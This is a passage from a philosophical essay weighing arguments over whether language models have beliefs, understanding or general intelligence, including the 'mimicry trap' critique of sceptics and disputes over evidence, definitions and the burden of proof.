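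The other debunking strategy uses a system's history to explain its behaviour without mental states. Vannacci's letter does this by appealing to how engineers build language models. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that neither strategy is a decisive refutation, and that both often assume their conclusion. They favour a "modest inflationism", in which we can credit models with states such as knowledge, belief and desire unless we find a good reason not to, but should be more cautious about conscious experience.

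Avoiding decisive refutation isn't a high standard, because a debunking argument can make it quite unlikely that a model has beliefs without ruling it out. Their conclusion is also modest partly because they restrict it to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms. For instance, they mention Dennett's view that attributing beliefs is justified if it helps us predict behaviour. On that view, a chess program can believe that its queen is in danger. Many deflationists could accept this and still deny that the program has beliefs in the sense they care about.

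### Scepticism that no performance could answer

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes what he calls the mimicry trap. A sceptic is already convinced that a certain kind of being can't have a capacity. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, the sceptic calls it imitation. Gilestro finds this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley, in research on animals and in responses to language models. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, for example, some critics accepted the result but denied that it was evidence of legal reasoning.

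That response can be reasonable by itself, as the law exam calculation showed, and Gilestro agrees that a single objection of this kind may be sound. The mistake is to keep reinterpreting the evidence so that nothing could count against the original conviction. He therefore asks sceptics to say what a system would have to do to convince them. Their answer must describe a test that somebody could in principle run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and be fixed before the results come in.

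Research on bumblebees shows how a test can distinguish imitation from something more. Loukola and colleagues let bees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward. When tested alone, the bees rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen the demonstrator move. Bees that could only copy would have rolled the same ball as the demonstrator.

Critics of language models differ in how well they answer Gilestro's question. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, which researchers can measure once someone specifies how reliable and how unfamiliar. Vannacci demands behaviour that the mechanism can't explain, a test that no ordinary computer could pass.

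However, Gilestro is too strict in treating failure to answer his question as enough to diagnose the trap. Whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, so a sceptic isn't being dogmatic if they can't name an examination of the note alone that would prove it genuine. Some philosophers think that understanding also depends on something besides performance, such as a history of contact with the things that words refer to. They need to argue for this, but evidence about a system's history could change their minds even if another test score couldn't.

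Gilestro also objects to critics who change their criteria after a machine meets them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But chess programs had shown that winning didn't require general intelligence, so critics were right to drop the criterion. Dropping a criterion after a machine met it would be suspicious if no one had found a way the machine could have done so without general intelligence.

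People who defend machine intelligence should meet the same standard. If they treat hallucinations, fragile reasoning and missing goals, one after another, as inessential, they should be able to say which failures would count against their claim.

### Evidence, definitions and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about what machines do, and others would remain even if everyone agreed about that.

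| Question in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do models cope with tasks unlike those they trained on? | Evidence | New tasks, with the standard for success fixed in advance |
| How often would a model succeed without the capacity? | Evidence | Testing specific rival explanations |
| Can a system learn meaning from text alone? | Evidence and definition | Saying which abilities meaning requires, then testing for them |
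| Does general intelligence require goals of one's own? | Definition | Reporting the abilities separately |
| What should we assume while the evidence is inconclusive? | Burden of proof | Stating probabilities and the costs of being wrong |

Even questions about evidence can depend on a definition. At Leiter Reports, one commenter said that language models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. Another replied that this claim is hard to evaluate, because in data with very many dimensions nearly every new input lies outside the range of the examples. Until the two commenters agree on what counts as interpolation, no result can show that a model has gone beyond it.

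On general intelligence, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that "human-level intelligence" is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* may be yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right to me, and it explains how Gilestro can reach the opposite conclusion from Quattrociocchi and colleagues when both cite Legg and Hutter's definition. Gilestro counts mathematics, programming and conversation as different environments, but acknowledges that a sceptic could count them all as one environment made of text. We can find out whether a particular system can do mathematics, write programs or pursue a goal for a week without settling how to count environments.

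The disagreement over who bears the burden of proof is harder to resolve by testing. Grzankowski and colleagues say that unless we have special reason to distrust appearances, only chauvinism would lead us to start by denying that language models have minds. Gilestro thinks the evidence has now shifted the burden to anyone who denies them intelligence altogether, though he considers this his most contested claim. Vannacci puts the burden on the other side. Each has chosen a default that favours their own conclusion if the evidence is inconclusive.

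Only someone who must choose between "it has the capacity" and "it doesn't" needs a default. Everyone else can give a probability and explain which rival explanations it allows for. Claiming that a model understands and claiming that it doesn't both require an argument, because the failure of an argument for one conclusion doesn't establish the other.

In practice, people often have to choose, and the right default then depends on what would happen if they were wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that institutions will trust AI systems with decisions they can't make reliably. A hospital deciding whether to use a model for diagnosis should therefore require good evidence that the model is accurate for patients like the hospital's own. The hospital doesn't have to decide whether the model understands medicine, and no argument about that would replace evidence of accuracy.
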